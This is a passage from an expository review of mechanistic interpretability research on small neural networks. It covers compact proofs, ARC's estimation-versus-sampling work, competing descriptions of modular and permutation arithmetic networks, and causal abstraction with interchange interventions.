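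A better fit should therefore give a better guarantee, and the 151 networks provide some evidence for this. Among proofs that treat the attention table as rank one, guarantees tended to be higher for networks whose tables were closer to rank one. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, closeness to rank one accounted for 41% of the variation in guarantees. Across different types of proof, however, those that use more of the interpretation are shorter but give weaker guarantees. Gross and colleagues compare this to compression, where a smaller file usually loses more information.

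Worst-case error bounds become a serious problem when errors pass through several steps. The attention table is the product of four matrices, each also close to rank one. Approximating each matrix separately, without multiplying them out, would take less computation, but the bound on the combined error would then be orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, making the guarantee useless.

A rough calculation shows why. Each entry in a product of these matrices is a sum of 32 terms. If every term has an error of 0.01 with a random sign, most of the errors cancel, and the total error is typically about 0.06. If all the signs agree, the total is 0.32, or 5.7 times as large. Three multiplications in a row could raise this factor to about 180, and a large language model has many more multiplications than that.

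Explaining why the errors cancel might avoid this, but Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation that people could understand. If the errors are small only because they are unrelated to each other, there may be no further structure to find.

Later research has used compact proofs mainly to evaluate interpretations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi present them as a test for any explanation of a network's mechanism, where a tighter guarantee indicates a more accurate explanation and a shorter proof indicates a simpler one. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applies this test to rival interpretations of networks that do arithmetic. Researchers have also applied formal guarantees to other interpretability tasks, such as the automated search for the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour, which is the subject of *Formal Mechanistic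 Interpretability* (2026).

### Estimates instead of proofs

In a proof, one can't assume that errors are unrelated just because nobody knows of a connection. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work of Gross and colleagues, wants to allow this assumption. In what ARC calls a heuristic argument, quantities count as independent until someone points out a reason they are not. The result is an estimate, which may be wrong.

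For a simple example, the absolute-value network relu(x) + relu(−x), we can calculate the mean and variance of the output without running the network on any input. Suppose x comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each unit then has a mean of 0.399, so the mean output is 0.798, which is correct. Each unit has a variance of 0.341, so the variance of the output would be 0.682 if the units were independent. But they are never active together, so they have a covariance of −0.159. The variance of a sum includes twice the covariance, which reduces the result to the correct value of 0.363.

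ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) uses random sampling as the standard for such estimates. If we run a network on N random inputs and average the outputs, the squared error is about the output's variance divided by N. ARC's "matching sampling principle" is the conjecture that every network has an explanation that an algorithm could use to make an equally good estimate in the same time. The explanation can't be much longer than the list of weights.

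The algorithm must also be "mechanistic", which ARC does not define formally. Informally, it should deduce its estimate from the structure of the network and never generalise from examples. Suppose its explanation implies an average output of 0, but the network returns 1 on all 100 inputs that the algorithm tries. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic algorithm may correct its estimate only for those 100 inputs, because it has found no structural reason for the network to return 1 on the others.

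The requirement as stated so far allows an explanation that just contains the answer. ARC's remedy is to split the input into two parts, choose a random value for one, and ask for the average output as the other varies. Each value gives a different question, and an explanation of limited length can't list all the answers. *Prospects for Alignment Automation* proposes hidden test tasks for the same reason.

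A summary of a talk, *Low probability estimation*, suggests that the principle could serve as a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. This would fit the definition in terms of θ and γ fairly well, since γ is useful if it makes statements about the model easier to settle. But ARC doesn't expect people to understand the explanations, which may be as incomprehensible as the network. Erasmus and colleagues' account would not count an explanation that people can't understand as an interpretation.

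### Beating sampling on random networks

By the end of 2025, ARC had a method for some simpler problems and a sketch of a proof for networks with random weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues completed the proof in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026). An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain layered network like the ReLU examples above. The task is to estimate its average output on normally distributed inputs.

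Their algorithm extends the calculation for the absolute-value network. It starts with the means and covariances of the inputs, then uses each layer's means and covariances to compute the next layer's. It can also track quantities called higher-order cumulants, which are zero for a normal distribution and so measure how far the activations depart from one. Tracking more of them takes longer but reduces the error if the layers are wide enough.

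Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers and sufficiently small errors, the algorithm can match the accuracy of sampling and run faster by a factor proportional to the width of the layers. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, and they tested ReLU networks by experiment. At a width of 256, with the same number of operations, the best versions' squared error was about 1,000 times lower than sampling's in networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times lower with four. With eight hidden layers, the versions that tracked the most cumulants did worse than sampling. The algorithm also often takes longer to run than sampling in practice, because nobody has optimised the code.

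The advantage over sampling is larger for rare events, which random tests easily miss. Using about as many operations as 5,695 runs of the network, the algorithm estimated probabilities of around two in a million with a typical error of under 30%. This matters for safety if the rare event is a dangerous output.

These results concern average error over many random networks, so they don't guarantee anything about a particular network. More importantly, they don't extend to trained networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training can make particular high-order cumulants important, so the algorithm would need extra information about which to track.

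ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks, shows how much work remains. It includes recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. One of these handles sequences of two numbers and has ten parameters. ARC used the signs and sizes of its weights to show that it errs only when the two numbers are almost equal, and to estimate an error rate of one in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Estimating that rate by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

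ARC also scores this explanation in bits of surprise. Every check that could easily have come out differently adds to the score, and so does anything about the accuracy that the explanation leaves surprising. The total is about 40 bits, most of it from two pairs of coefficients that match to within one part in 2,000. An explanation counts as full understanding if its score is no higher than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the weights. ARC thinks this one plausibly qualifies.

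The largest network that ARC believes it more or less understands has 32 parameters. Another, with 16 hidden units and 432 parameters, finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. ARC worked out roughly what five of its units compute. One of them, for example, holds the largest of the numbers before the latest one. ARC also built a network by hand on the same principle, and it is 99% accurate. But most of the trained network's other units remain unexplained, and the errors in the approximate descriptions add up. So the partial interpretation doesn't yield an estimate of the trained network's accuracy that can compete with sampling.

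### Interpretation at a chosen precision

Both the proofs and the estimates require deciding how much error to accept. Dmitry Vaintrob argues in *Dmitry's Koan* that every interpretation involves such a decision, stated or not: "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision."

He illustrates this with two extremes that nobody would accept. A table of how often each word follows the previous two or three can match most of a large language model's improvement in loss over an untrained network. Yet even a very small transformer predicts text better than this table, so the table hardly explains the large model. At the other extreme, one could demand an explanation of every digit of every weight, including whatever is due to noise in the data or the random starting point.

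Requiring an explanation of everything that improves the loss would still be too strict, because networks also memorise individual training examples. It is better to ignore whatever doesn't help on new data, but there is no sharp boundary between memorisation and what does help. For example, a memorised quotation that was shared a few dozen times online may well appear again in new text.

The four-number networks fit this view well. "Attend to large numbers and copy them" is a good account of their accuracy if an error of one percentage point is acceptable, but not at a precision of 0.01 percentage points. The networks are wrong on 0.08% of sequences on average, and failures to copy small numbers can explain only about 0.014%. The rest must come from details the description leaves out.

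Vaintrob proposes that researchers repeat their experiments on a deliberately degraded model. They would choose a level of loss and degrade the model to that level, for instance by adding noise to its weights or using an earlier training checkpoint. If the result persists, it probably doesn't depend on memorised details. Maiti, Rosas and colleagues (2026), including Vaintrob, also argue in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* that interpretability methods should explicitly account for scale.

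One difficulty with the proposal, raised in a comment under *Dmitry's Koan*, is that some abilities may appear only once a model is good enough, as seems to happen when language models learn to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. A degraded model might lack the mechanism altogether, and the experiment would then fail even if the interpretation of the original model was right.

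## Networks that do modular and group arithmetic, and their rival descriptions

Gross and colleagues tested a single description of their networks. But for networks that add numbers on a circle or combine rearrangements of a list, teams have published competing descriptions, sometimes of what seems to be the same network. These tasks are simple enough to work through by hand, so they are a good place to ask whether a trained model has only one correct description.

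### Addition as rotation

Addition modulo p keeps only the remainder after dividing by p. A clock face works modulo 12, so three hours after 10 is 1. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. The network receives the numbers a and b as unrelated symbols and scores each of the 113 possible answers c. It soon learned the 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs it was trained on, but it needed about 10,000 passes through the training data before it could add the remaining pairs. Researchers call this delay grokking.

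According to Nanda and colleagues, the network turns addition into rotation. Choose a whole number k, the frequency, and let w = 360° × k/p. The network represents a by the cosine and sine of the angle wa, and does the same for b. It then combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:

- cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
- sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

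Finally, it gives each answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct remainder.

For 3 + 4 modulo 5 with k = 1, each step is 72°, so 3 is at 216° and 4 is at 288°. Their cosines are −0.81 and 0.31, and their sines are −0.59 and −0.95. The identities give a cosine of −0.81 and a sine of 0.59 for the sum, which correspond to 144°. This is the position of 2, the remainder when 7 is divided by 5. The table gives the scores for two frequencies.

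| Answer c | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

Either frequency alone would pick the right answer, but adding them increases its lead from 0.69 to 2.5. Adding frequencies matters much more when the modulus is large. With k = 1 alone and a modulus of 113, the right answer would lead its neighbour by only 0.0015, and a tiny error could reverse their order. The trained network uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbour about −2.

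It takes one line to prove that the formula adds every pair correctly, because its cosines all equal 1 only at the right answer. But the proof applies to the network only if the formula describes the network closely enough.

### Evidence from the weights

Each ReLU unit has a weight for each of the 113 answers. Nanda and colleagues split this table of weights into waves, and ten of them, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, reproduce it with an error of less than 0.55%. They also measured what the units contribute to each wave. For the cosine wave with k = 14, the contribution is mostly

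44.6 cos(wa) cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa) sin(wb).

The identity requires these two coefficients to be equal, and they nearly are. For each of the ten waves, a single multiple of cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)) accounts for 93% to 98% of the variation in the contribution.

The team then tested the description by ablation, or removing parts of the network's computation. Keeping only the parts of the activations that feed the ten waves halved the loss. Removing only those parts raised the loss from less than a millionth to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from giving every answer the same probability.

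Both results are good evidence that the network relies on these waves. The improvement in the loss also means the description is slightly better at addition than the network. The formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores, and the remaining 5% mostly increases the loss.

Nanda and colleagues used this description to follow the procedure as it formed. The loss on unseen pairs stayed flat until about 9,400 passes through the data. But when they kept only the five frequencies, the loss began to fall much earlier, so the procedure was developing well before the network could use it on new pairs. The sudden improvement came when weight decay, which pushes weights to be small during training, removed what the network had memorised.

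### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call this procedure the Clock and describe a different one that gives the same answers. The Clock needs to multiply a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. Attention makes this possible because one input can set the weight that another receives. The team trained a transformer with constant attention to add modulo 59. This network can only average its two inputs before they reach the ReLU units, but it still learned to add perfectly.

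It uses what they call the Pizza procedure. For 3 + 4 modulo 5, with k = 1, the steps are:

- Place 3 and 4 on the circle, at 216° and 288°.
- Take the point halfway between them. It lies inside the circle, in the direction 252°, at a distance of 0.81 from the centre.
- Double the angle. The result is 504°, which is the same direction as 144°, the position of 2.

The pair 0 and 2 has the same sum. Its midpoint is in the direction 72°, and doubling this also gives 144°, but the midpoint is only 0.31 from the centre. The Pizza's score for an answer c includes this distance:

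|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The Clock's score has no such factor. If two numbers are directly opposite each other on the circle, like 1 and 7 on a clock face, their midpoint is the centre and has no direction, so the Pizza fails. Other frequencies can compensate. With k = 2, the distances in the example swap, becoming 0.31 for the pair 3 and 4 and 0.81 for the pair 0 and 2.

Both networks always answer correctly, so their answers can't be used to tell them apart. To separate them, Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from the representation of the inputs. The network with constant attention fell to 32.8% accuracy and failed completely for certain values of a − b. The Pizza formula predicts this pattern, and it accounted for 99% of the variation in the reduced network's scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. In the network with ordinary attention, accuracy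 with one circle did not depend on a − b.

Whether the two networks compute the same function depends on which outputs we compare. They use different procedures to reach the same final answers, but their full lists of 59 scores differ.

Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with attention partway between constant and ordinary. As the strength of attention increased, the networks switched quite abruptly from the Pizza to the Clock, and wider networks switched at higher strengths. Some networks seemed to use the Clock for some circles and the Pizza for others. Many fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer networks, and about 6% to 12% of deeper ones, arranged the numbers in clean circles. The others used lines or more complicated curves, which the team left unexplained.

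### Rectangles under a curve

The Pizza algorithm requires the ReLU units to double an angle. Zhong and colleagues ran the network on every input and confirmed that the units do this, but did not explain how. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) gives an explanation based on the weights of networks with constant attention.

Let s = w(a + b)/2, the angle that the network has to double. Each unit has an angle φ of its own. Apart from a scaling factor, its output is relu(cos(s + φ)), and its weight for the answer c is cos(wc + 2φ). The angles of the different units are spread fairly evenly around the circle, about 3° apart for one of the frequencies. Adding up the units' contributions is therefore close to calculating an area under a curve:

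∫ relu(cos(s + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)),

where φ goes once around the circle. Each unit supplies one rectangle. Its weights set the width, and the value of the curve at φ sets the height. The doubling works because the ReLU cuts off the negative half of a wave. What is left includes a smaller wave at twice the frequency, and the 2φ in the weights selects it.

In the main network, which uses four frequencies, the sum differs from the exact area by 3% to 5%. Yip and colleagues also calculated upper limits on this error from the weights, without running all the inputs, as in a compact proof. These limits, between 48% and 70%, are loose because the calculation doesn't account for errors in neighbouring rectangles that cancel, but a limit below 100% still shows that the description captures something about the units. Among 151 networks trained from different random starts, 100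 had main input and output frequencies that matched as expected in every unit. In these networks, the actual errors were below 10% for 82% of the frequencies.

One result didn't fit. The Clock formula accounted for 98% of the variation in the main network's scores, and the Pizza formula for only 86%, although the network has constant attention and uses the Pizza's steps. Yip and colleagues traced this to a weaker response that most units have at twice their main frequency. It adds a term to the score proportional to

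−cos(w(a − b)) × cos(w(a + b − c)).

If a and b are nearly opposite, w(a − b) is close to 180° and the first factor is close to 1, so the extra term supports the right answer where the Pizza's own signal disappears. With this correction, the scores look like the Clock's, so anyone who chose between the two descriptions by their fit to the scores would choose the wrong procedure.

### One template for several procedures

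McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm, which they base on the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem splits arithmetic with a large modulus into arithmetic with smaller ones. For example, 91 = 7 × 13, so a number from 0 to 90 is fixed by its remainders after division by 7 and 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10, because it is the only number in that range that appears in both the sequence 3, 10, 17, ... and the sequence 10, 23, 36, ...

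A prime such as 113 can't be split like this, but waves allow an approximate version. In the table for 3 + 4 modulo 5, the frequency k = 1 gives positive scores to 1, 2 and 3, while k = 2 gives positive scores to 0, 2 and 4. Only 2, the correct answer, is in both sets. McCracken and colleagues prove that a first-layer ReLU unit whose inputs follow a single wave is active only on a set of this kind. They found such units in plain layered networks as well as in Clock and Pizza transformers.

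Their theory also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. For a modulus of 113, their theorem implies that six random frequencies are enough, with 90% probability, to make the right answer score higher than every other answer by at least a tenth of the maximum score. For a modulus of 10,000, nine are enough. In the networks they trained, the number of frequencies did grow with the logarithm of the modulus.

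McCracken and colleagues' template is useful for questions about all these networks, such as what will happen with a larger modulus. But it doesn't imply that removing circles will make one network fail at certain values of a − b and not another. They compare the template to a search algorithm that programmers can implement with different data structures, which seems apt. On that view, the Clock and the Pizza are competing accounts of a given network's steps, but both are compatible with the template.

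Whether a network seems to have a simple description can depend on the terms used to describe it. Earlier analyses of networks that multiply modulo a prime found that they used all frequencies at once, which suggested a less interpretable procedure. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the choice of waves. Modulo 5, every number except 0 is a power of 2, since the first four powers are 2, 4, 3 and 1. The number 3 is the third power, so one can multiply 3 by 3 by adding the exponents, 3 + 3 = 6. The powers repeat every four steps, so the sixth power equals the second, which is 4. If the waves run over the exponents instead of the numbers, only a few frequencies matter in the trained network, and multiplication becomes addition on a circle.

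Larger models may use none of these methods. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama, a family of language models from Meta, uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about weekdays and months. It reports this even though language models often arrange weekdays and months in circles internally, which might suggest that they add angles.

### Two accounts of how networks compose permutations

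A permutation rearranges a list, for example by swapping its first two items. Doing one permutation after another gives another permutation, and the order usually matters. Every permutation has an inverse that undoes it. More generally, a group is a set with an associative operation for combining its elements, an identity element that changes nothing, and an inverse for every element. The whole numbers from 0 to 112 form a group under addition modulo 113. The 120 permutations of five items form another, called S₅.

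Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks with one layer of ReLU units to compose two elements, a and b, of a group. They describe the trained networks using matrix representations. A representation gives each element x a matrix ρ(x), so that multiplying matrices corresponds to composing elements. For a permutation x, ρ(x) can be the matrix of zeros and ones that rearranges a list in the same way. In their description, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and scores each possible answer c by the trace, or diagonal sum, of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the inverse of c.

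With permutation matrices of zeros and ones, the trace is the number of items left in place. If c is the right answer, c⁻¹ undoes the composition, so all five items stay in place and the trace is 5. In general, the trace for c is the number of items that c sends to the right position. For addition modulo p, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), so the Clock is a special case.

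The scores of their main S₅ network fit this well. The network uses two representations. The "standard" one is the table of zeros and ones without the part that all permutations share, and the "sign" one is 1 if a permutation takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. Their traces account for 84.8% of the variation in the scores. Networks with other random starts often used other representations. Chughtai and colleagues take this as evidence that networks share a general method but not its details.

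Stander and colleagues studied the same task and reached a different conclusion in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023). A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group, such as the 24 permutations in S₅ that leave the first item in place. Combining each of its members with the same permutation gives a coset, such as the 24 permutations that send the first item to position 3. In their account, each ReLU unit is associated with a coset X. The unit receives one number from each input, and the two numbers cancel if the composition of the inputs is in X. If they don't cancel, the unit can become active and lower the scores of the answers in X relative to the others. Together, the units rule out every wrong answer.

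The two accounts disagree about what the ReLU units do. Chughtai and colleagues say that the units multiply matrices and the last layer compares the product with each answer. Stander and colleagues say that the units eliminate answers and that no step multiplies matrices. Both descriptions give the right answer for every input.

### A third account that contains both

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* re-examined this kind of network and concluded that both teams had found real properties of individual units, but neither had explained how the units work together. Chughtai and colleagues treated the ReLU step as a black box. The coset account covers only the cases where a unit's two inputs must cancel. It doesn't rule out inputs that nearly cancel in many other cases, which would cause the network to make mistakes.

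The third account is easiest to follow for lists of three items. The network applies y first, then x. It has nine units, one for each pair of a starting position j and a final position i. Suppose y moves the item in position j to position m, and x moves the item in position n to position i. The unit's output is relu(n − m). If n = m, the composition takes j to i, and the output is zero. The network subtracts the unit's output from the score of every answer that takes j to i.

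Suppose y swaps positions 1 and 2, and x swaps positions 2 and 3. The nine units have these outputs:

| | To position 1 | To position 2 | To position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From position 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| From position 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| From position 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correct composition moves 1 to 3, 2 to 1 and 3 to 2, and it loses 0 points. Leaving everything in place loses 0 + 2 + 0 = 2 points, and the other four permutations lose 1 or 2.

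The same calculation works for lists of any length. For any answer, the differences n − m add up to zero, because n and m each run through all the positions once. A wrong answer has at least one nonzero difference, so at least one must be positive, and the answer loses points, while the right answer loses none. The argument also works if the network replaces the position numbers with any other distinct numbers, as long as all units use the same ones.

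This explains why both earlier accounts seemed right. The number n depends only on which position x sends to i, so it is the same for a whole coset of permutations. It is also entry i of the product of x's matrix and the list (1, 2, 3). Yet the calculation never multiplies the two permutations' matrices. The third account also explains why networks learn the standard representation of S₅ more often than another one whose matrices are equally large, because the standard one needs at least 25 units and the other needs 100.

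To test the accounts, the paper turns them into compact proofs for 100 networks trained on S₅. Running every input takes 2.2 seconds on average and gives an exact accuracy of 100%. A proof based on the third account takes 0.75 seconds. It guarantees at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks but 0% for about half, and the average guarantee is 50.4%. Many of the networks for which the proof failed were found to depart from the account, either because their units use different sets of numbers or because some pairs of positions have no unit. Without these networks, the average guarantee is 91.7%.

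The coset account gave a guarantee of 0% for every network. The paper does not treat this as a refutation, because the translation into a proof may have been too pessimistic. But it weakens the evidence for the account, which Stander and colleagues had supported by intervening on activations. The same interventions gave similar results on a network for which the coset account could not be true.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

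In the dispute over group arithmetic, more evidence led to a better account. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the usual tests would single out one explanation if researchers tried every candidate. They used networks that compute simple logical functions, mainly XOR (addition modulo 2), which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

The following network computes XOR with two ReLU units:

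relu(A + B) − 2 × relu(A + B − 1).

| A, B | First unit | Second unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

To read the network as a logical procedure, we have to decide which activations count as "true". If both 1 and 2 count as true for the first unit, it computes "A or B". The second unit computes "A and B", and the output is true when the first unit is true and the second is not. But if only 1 counts as true for the first unit, that unit computes XOR and the output copies it. Both readings match every row of the table.

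Méloux and colleagues trained a somewhat larger network, with two layers of three units. They found 85 circuits, which are parts of the network that compute XOR correctly when everything else is removed. For each circuit, they then listed the ways of assigning logical operations to its units that were consistent with the units' activations. They found an average of 536 per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

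Their other search started from an algorithm and used a stricter test, which replaces some of a network's activations with those from another input and checks that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. In the two-unit example, this rules out the second reading. Say the network runs on (1, 1), but its first unit is given its activation for (0, 1), which is 1. If that unit alone determined the answer, the output would be 1, but it is 1 − 2 = −1, well below the "true" value. The first reading passes all such tests. For the trained network, however, Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms and found 159 ways of matching them to its units that passed perfectly, including at least one for each algorithm.

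Larger networks had more explanations. When the layers grew from two units to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started from algorithms. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions. This fits the idea that there are so many explanations partly because XOR is a very simple task with only four possible inputs.

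The totals probably exaggerate the disagreement, because Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different units, and count two circuits separately even if they differ by a single unnecessary connection. But two different algorithms can pass the same strict test, however one counts.

They think an explanation that is good enough to predict or control a model could be acceptable even if others would do equally well. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the same motions in terms of different quantities. Getting a unique explanation would require stricter criteria, such as accounting for every part of the network, including parts the explanation would otherwise leave out. Preferring the simplest explanation was not enough to single one out in their experiments, and they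 suspect that uniqueness may sometimes be impossible.

### The case for a single explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use an argument from coincidence to claim that a network has one ideal internal explanation. Their argument relies on a strict criterion. The explanation must predict the activations at every layer, even when researchers intervene on the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would presumably say that most of the explanations Méloux and colleagues counted are incomplete.

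The two-unit network supports them to some extent. "The first unit computes A or B" predicts only whether the unit's activation will be zero or positive. "The first unit computes A + B" predicts the activation exactly, and both logical readings follow from it. So the readings need not be rival theories, since each contains part of the information in this more precise description. Similarly, the third account of the group networks implies the correct parts of the matrix and coset accounts.

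However, the description that predicts every activation exactly is the trace, which is unique only because it omits nothing. A description that people can use has to omit something, and the argument gives no reason to expect only one good way to do that. For the network with constant attention, "Pizza" is short but gives the wrong scores when a and b are nearly opposite. Adding the doubled frequencies corrects most of these errors, and adding the exact angle of every unit would correct more. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could reply that these descriptions are successive approximations to the same explanation, which is plausible for this network. It is less plausible for the XOR network, where two different algorithms passed the same interventions and neither refines the other.

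## A mapping that lets any algorithm describe any network

The test that two different algorithms passed on the same XOR network comes from the theory of causal abstraction. Atticus Geiger and colleagues set out its general form in *Causal Abstraction* (2023). In this theory, a network carries out an algorithm if changing a value inside the network has the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding value in the algorithm. Someone has to choose which values correspond, and this choice has turned out to be the theory's weak point.

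### Swapping activations between two inputs

The usual example is the hierarchical equality task, which psychologists have used to test children and animals for abstract thought. The input is two pairs of items, and the answer is yes if the items are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. So the answer is yes for AA BB and AB CD, but no for AA BC. An obvious algorithm has two inner variables. B₁ is true if the items in the first pair are equal, and B₂ is true if the items in the second pair are. The algorithm answers yes if B₁ and B₂ have the same value.

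Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a small ReLU network for this task, whose four inputs we can take to be zeros and ones. Its first layer is two copies of the absolute-value network, one for each pair:

- h₁ = relu(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = relu(x₂ − x₁)
- h₃ = relu(x₃ − x₄) and h₄ = relu(x₄ − x₃)

Let d = h₁ + h₂ and e = h₃ + h₄. Each is 0 if its pair is equal and 1 if it isn't. The later layers compute y = relu(|d − e| − 0.99(d + e)), which is 0.01 if exactly one pair is equal and 0 otherwise. The network's answer is yes if y = 0.

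An alignment map states which activations stand for which variables. Here, B₁ is true if h₁ = h₂, and B₂ is true if h₃ = h₄. To test this, we use interchange interventions:

1. Run the network on one input, the base, and on another, the source.
2. Run it on the base again, but replace h₁ and h₂ with their values from the source.
3. Do the same in the algorithm, replacing the base's B₁ with the source's.
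4. Compare the two answers.

| Run | h₁, h₂ | h₃, h₄ | Network's answer | B₁, B₂ | Algorithm's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | yes | true, true | yes |
| Source (1, 0, 1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | yes | false, false | yes |
| Base with the source's first pair | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | no | false, true | no |

Both inputs give yes, but the mixture gives no, just as the algorithm predicts.

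The test can also refute a description. Suppose someone claims that h₁ and h₂ store the value of x₁. x₁ is 0 in both the base (0, 1, 0, 0) and the source (0, 0, 0, 0), so the swap should change nothing, but it changes the network's answer from no to yes.

Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes it as a graded measure of faithfulness.

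### Maps that mix the units

Trained networks rarely store each variable in its own units. If one unit holds p + q and another holds p − q, swapping either unit changes both p and q. We can still change p alone by translating the two activations into p and q, swapping p, and translating back.

In general, the alignment map φ (phi) translates all the activations of a layer into an equally long list of new coordinates. It must be bijective, so that each list of activations has its own list of coordinates and the inverse map φ⁻¹ can recover the activations. Distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to adjust φ so that the network's answers after swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible. For a network trained on hierarchical equality, Geiger and colleagues report that nobody could match B₁ and B₂ to separate sets of units, but that rotating the space of activations was enough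 to separate them.

A rotation only mixes activations in fixed proportions. The definition of causal abstraction also permits much more complicated maps, and Geiger and colleagues give an example of what these can do. Consider a circuit with two inner values:

- D₁ is 1 if the first pair is equal, and 0 otherwise.
- D₂ is 1 if the two pairs are alike, and 0 otherwise. The circuit computes it from all four inputs in one step.

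The output copies D₂, and nothing uses D₁. This circuit doesn't seem to compare the results for the two pairs, since no value records whether the second pair is equal. But we can define B₁ as D₁, and B₂ as 1 if D₁ = D₂ and 0 otherwise. To translate back, we set D₁ to B₁, and D₂ to 1 if B₁ = B₂ and 0 otherwise.

In one example, both pairs are equal in the base and unequal in the source. The base has D₁ = 1 and D₂ = 1, so B₁ and B₂ are both 1. The source has D₁ = 0 and D₂ = 1, so B₁ and B₂ are both 0. Putting the source's B₁ into the base gives B₁ = 0 and B₂ = 1, which translates back to D₁ = 0 and D₂ = 0. The circuit then outputs 0, meaning no, as the algorithm predicts.

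Every other swap works too. But the algorithm's last step, comparing B₁ with B₂, happens in the map, and the circuit only copies the result.

### A theorem about unrestricted maps

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that such a map exists in nearly every case. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and digital images.
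- Different inputs give different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some list of activations that leads to it.
- The network is large enough to give each variable of the algorithm a coordinate of its own, in a suitable order, with at least one coordinate left over in each layer.
- The network performs the task correctly.

If these conditions hold, then for any algorithm that performs the same task as the network, there is an alignment map under which the two agree after every interchange intervention. "Any algorithm" here means any method of doing the network's task correctly. The theorem doesn't apply to, for example, a procedure for translating French and a network that adds numbers.

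The proof constructs the map one layer at a time. Only countably many lists of activations can occur in a layer, because there are countably many inputs, while the real numbers are uncountable. In each coordinate, φ can therefore give every list a different number. Any single coordinate then identifies the whole input, which determines the value of every variable in the algorithm.

A swap combines a coordinate from the source with the remaining coordinates from the base. Such a combination never occurs in an ordinary run, so we can choose which activations φ⁻¹ returns for it. The coordinates identify both inputs, which determine the answer the algorithm would give after the swap. By the third assumption, some list of activations leads to that answer. Small changes to the list don't alter the answer, so there are uncountably many such lists, enough to give every combination its own. The leftover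 coordinate carries information about earlier variables to the next layer.

For a network with four binary inputs and an algorithm with one inner variable, there are 16 × 16 = 256 ways to pair a source input with a base input. The two inputs are the same in 16 of these pairs. For the other 240, φ⁻¹ works as a lookup table of the algorithm's answers.

The result depends on the assumption that different inputs give different activations. The hand-built network violates it, because (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0) both set all its units to zero. No map can recover x₁ from those zeros, so an algorithm that stores x₁ can't describe that layer. A network that discards information is therefore harder to misdescribe, but this helps little with language models. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost surely keep all inputs distinct, if we ignore rounding. They also checked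 1.28 million inputs to a small network trained on hierarchical equality and found no two with the same activations.

### Networks with random weights

Sutter and colleagues trained maps of increasing complexity, because a proof that a map exists doesn't imply that anyone can find it. The most complex were reversible neural networks, whose inputs can be computed from their outputs.

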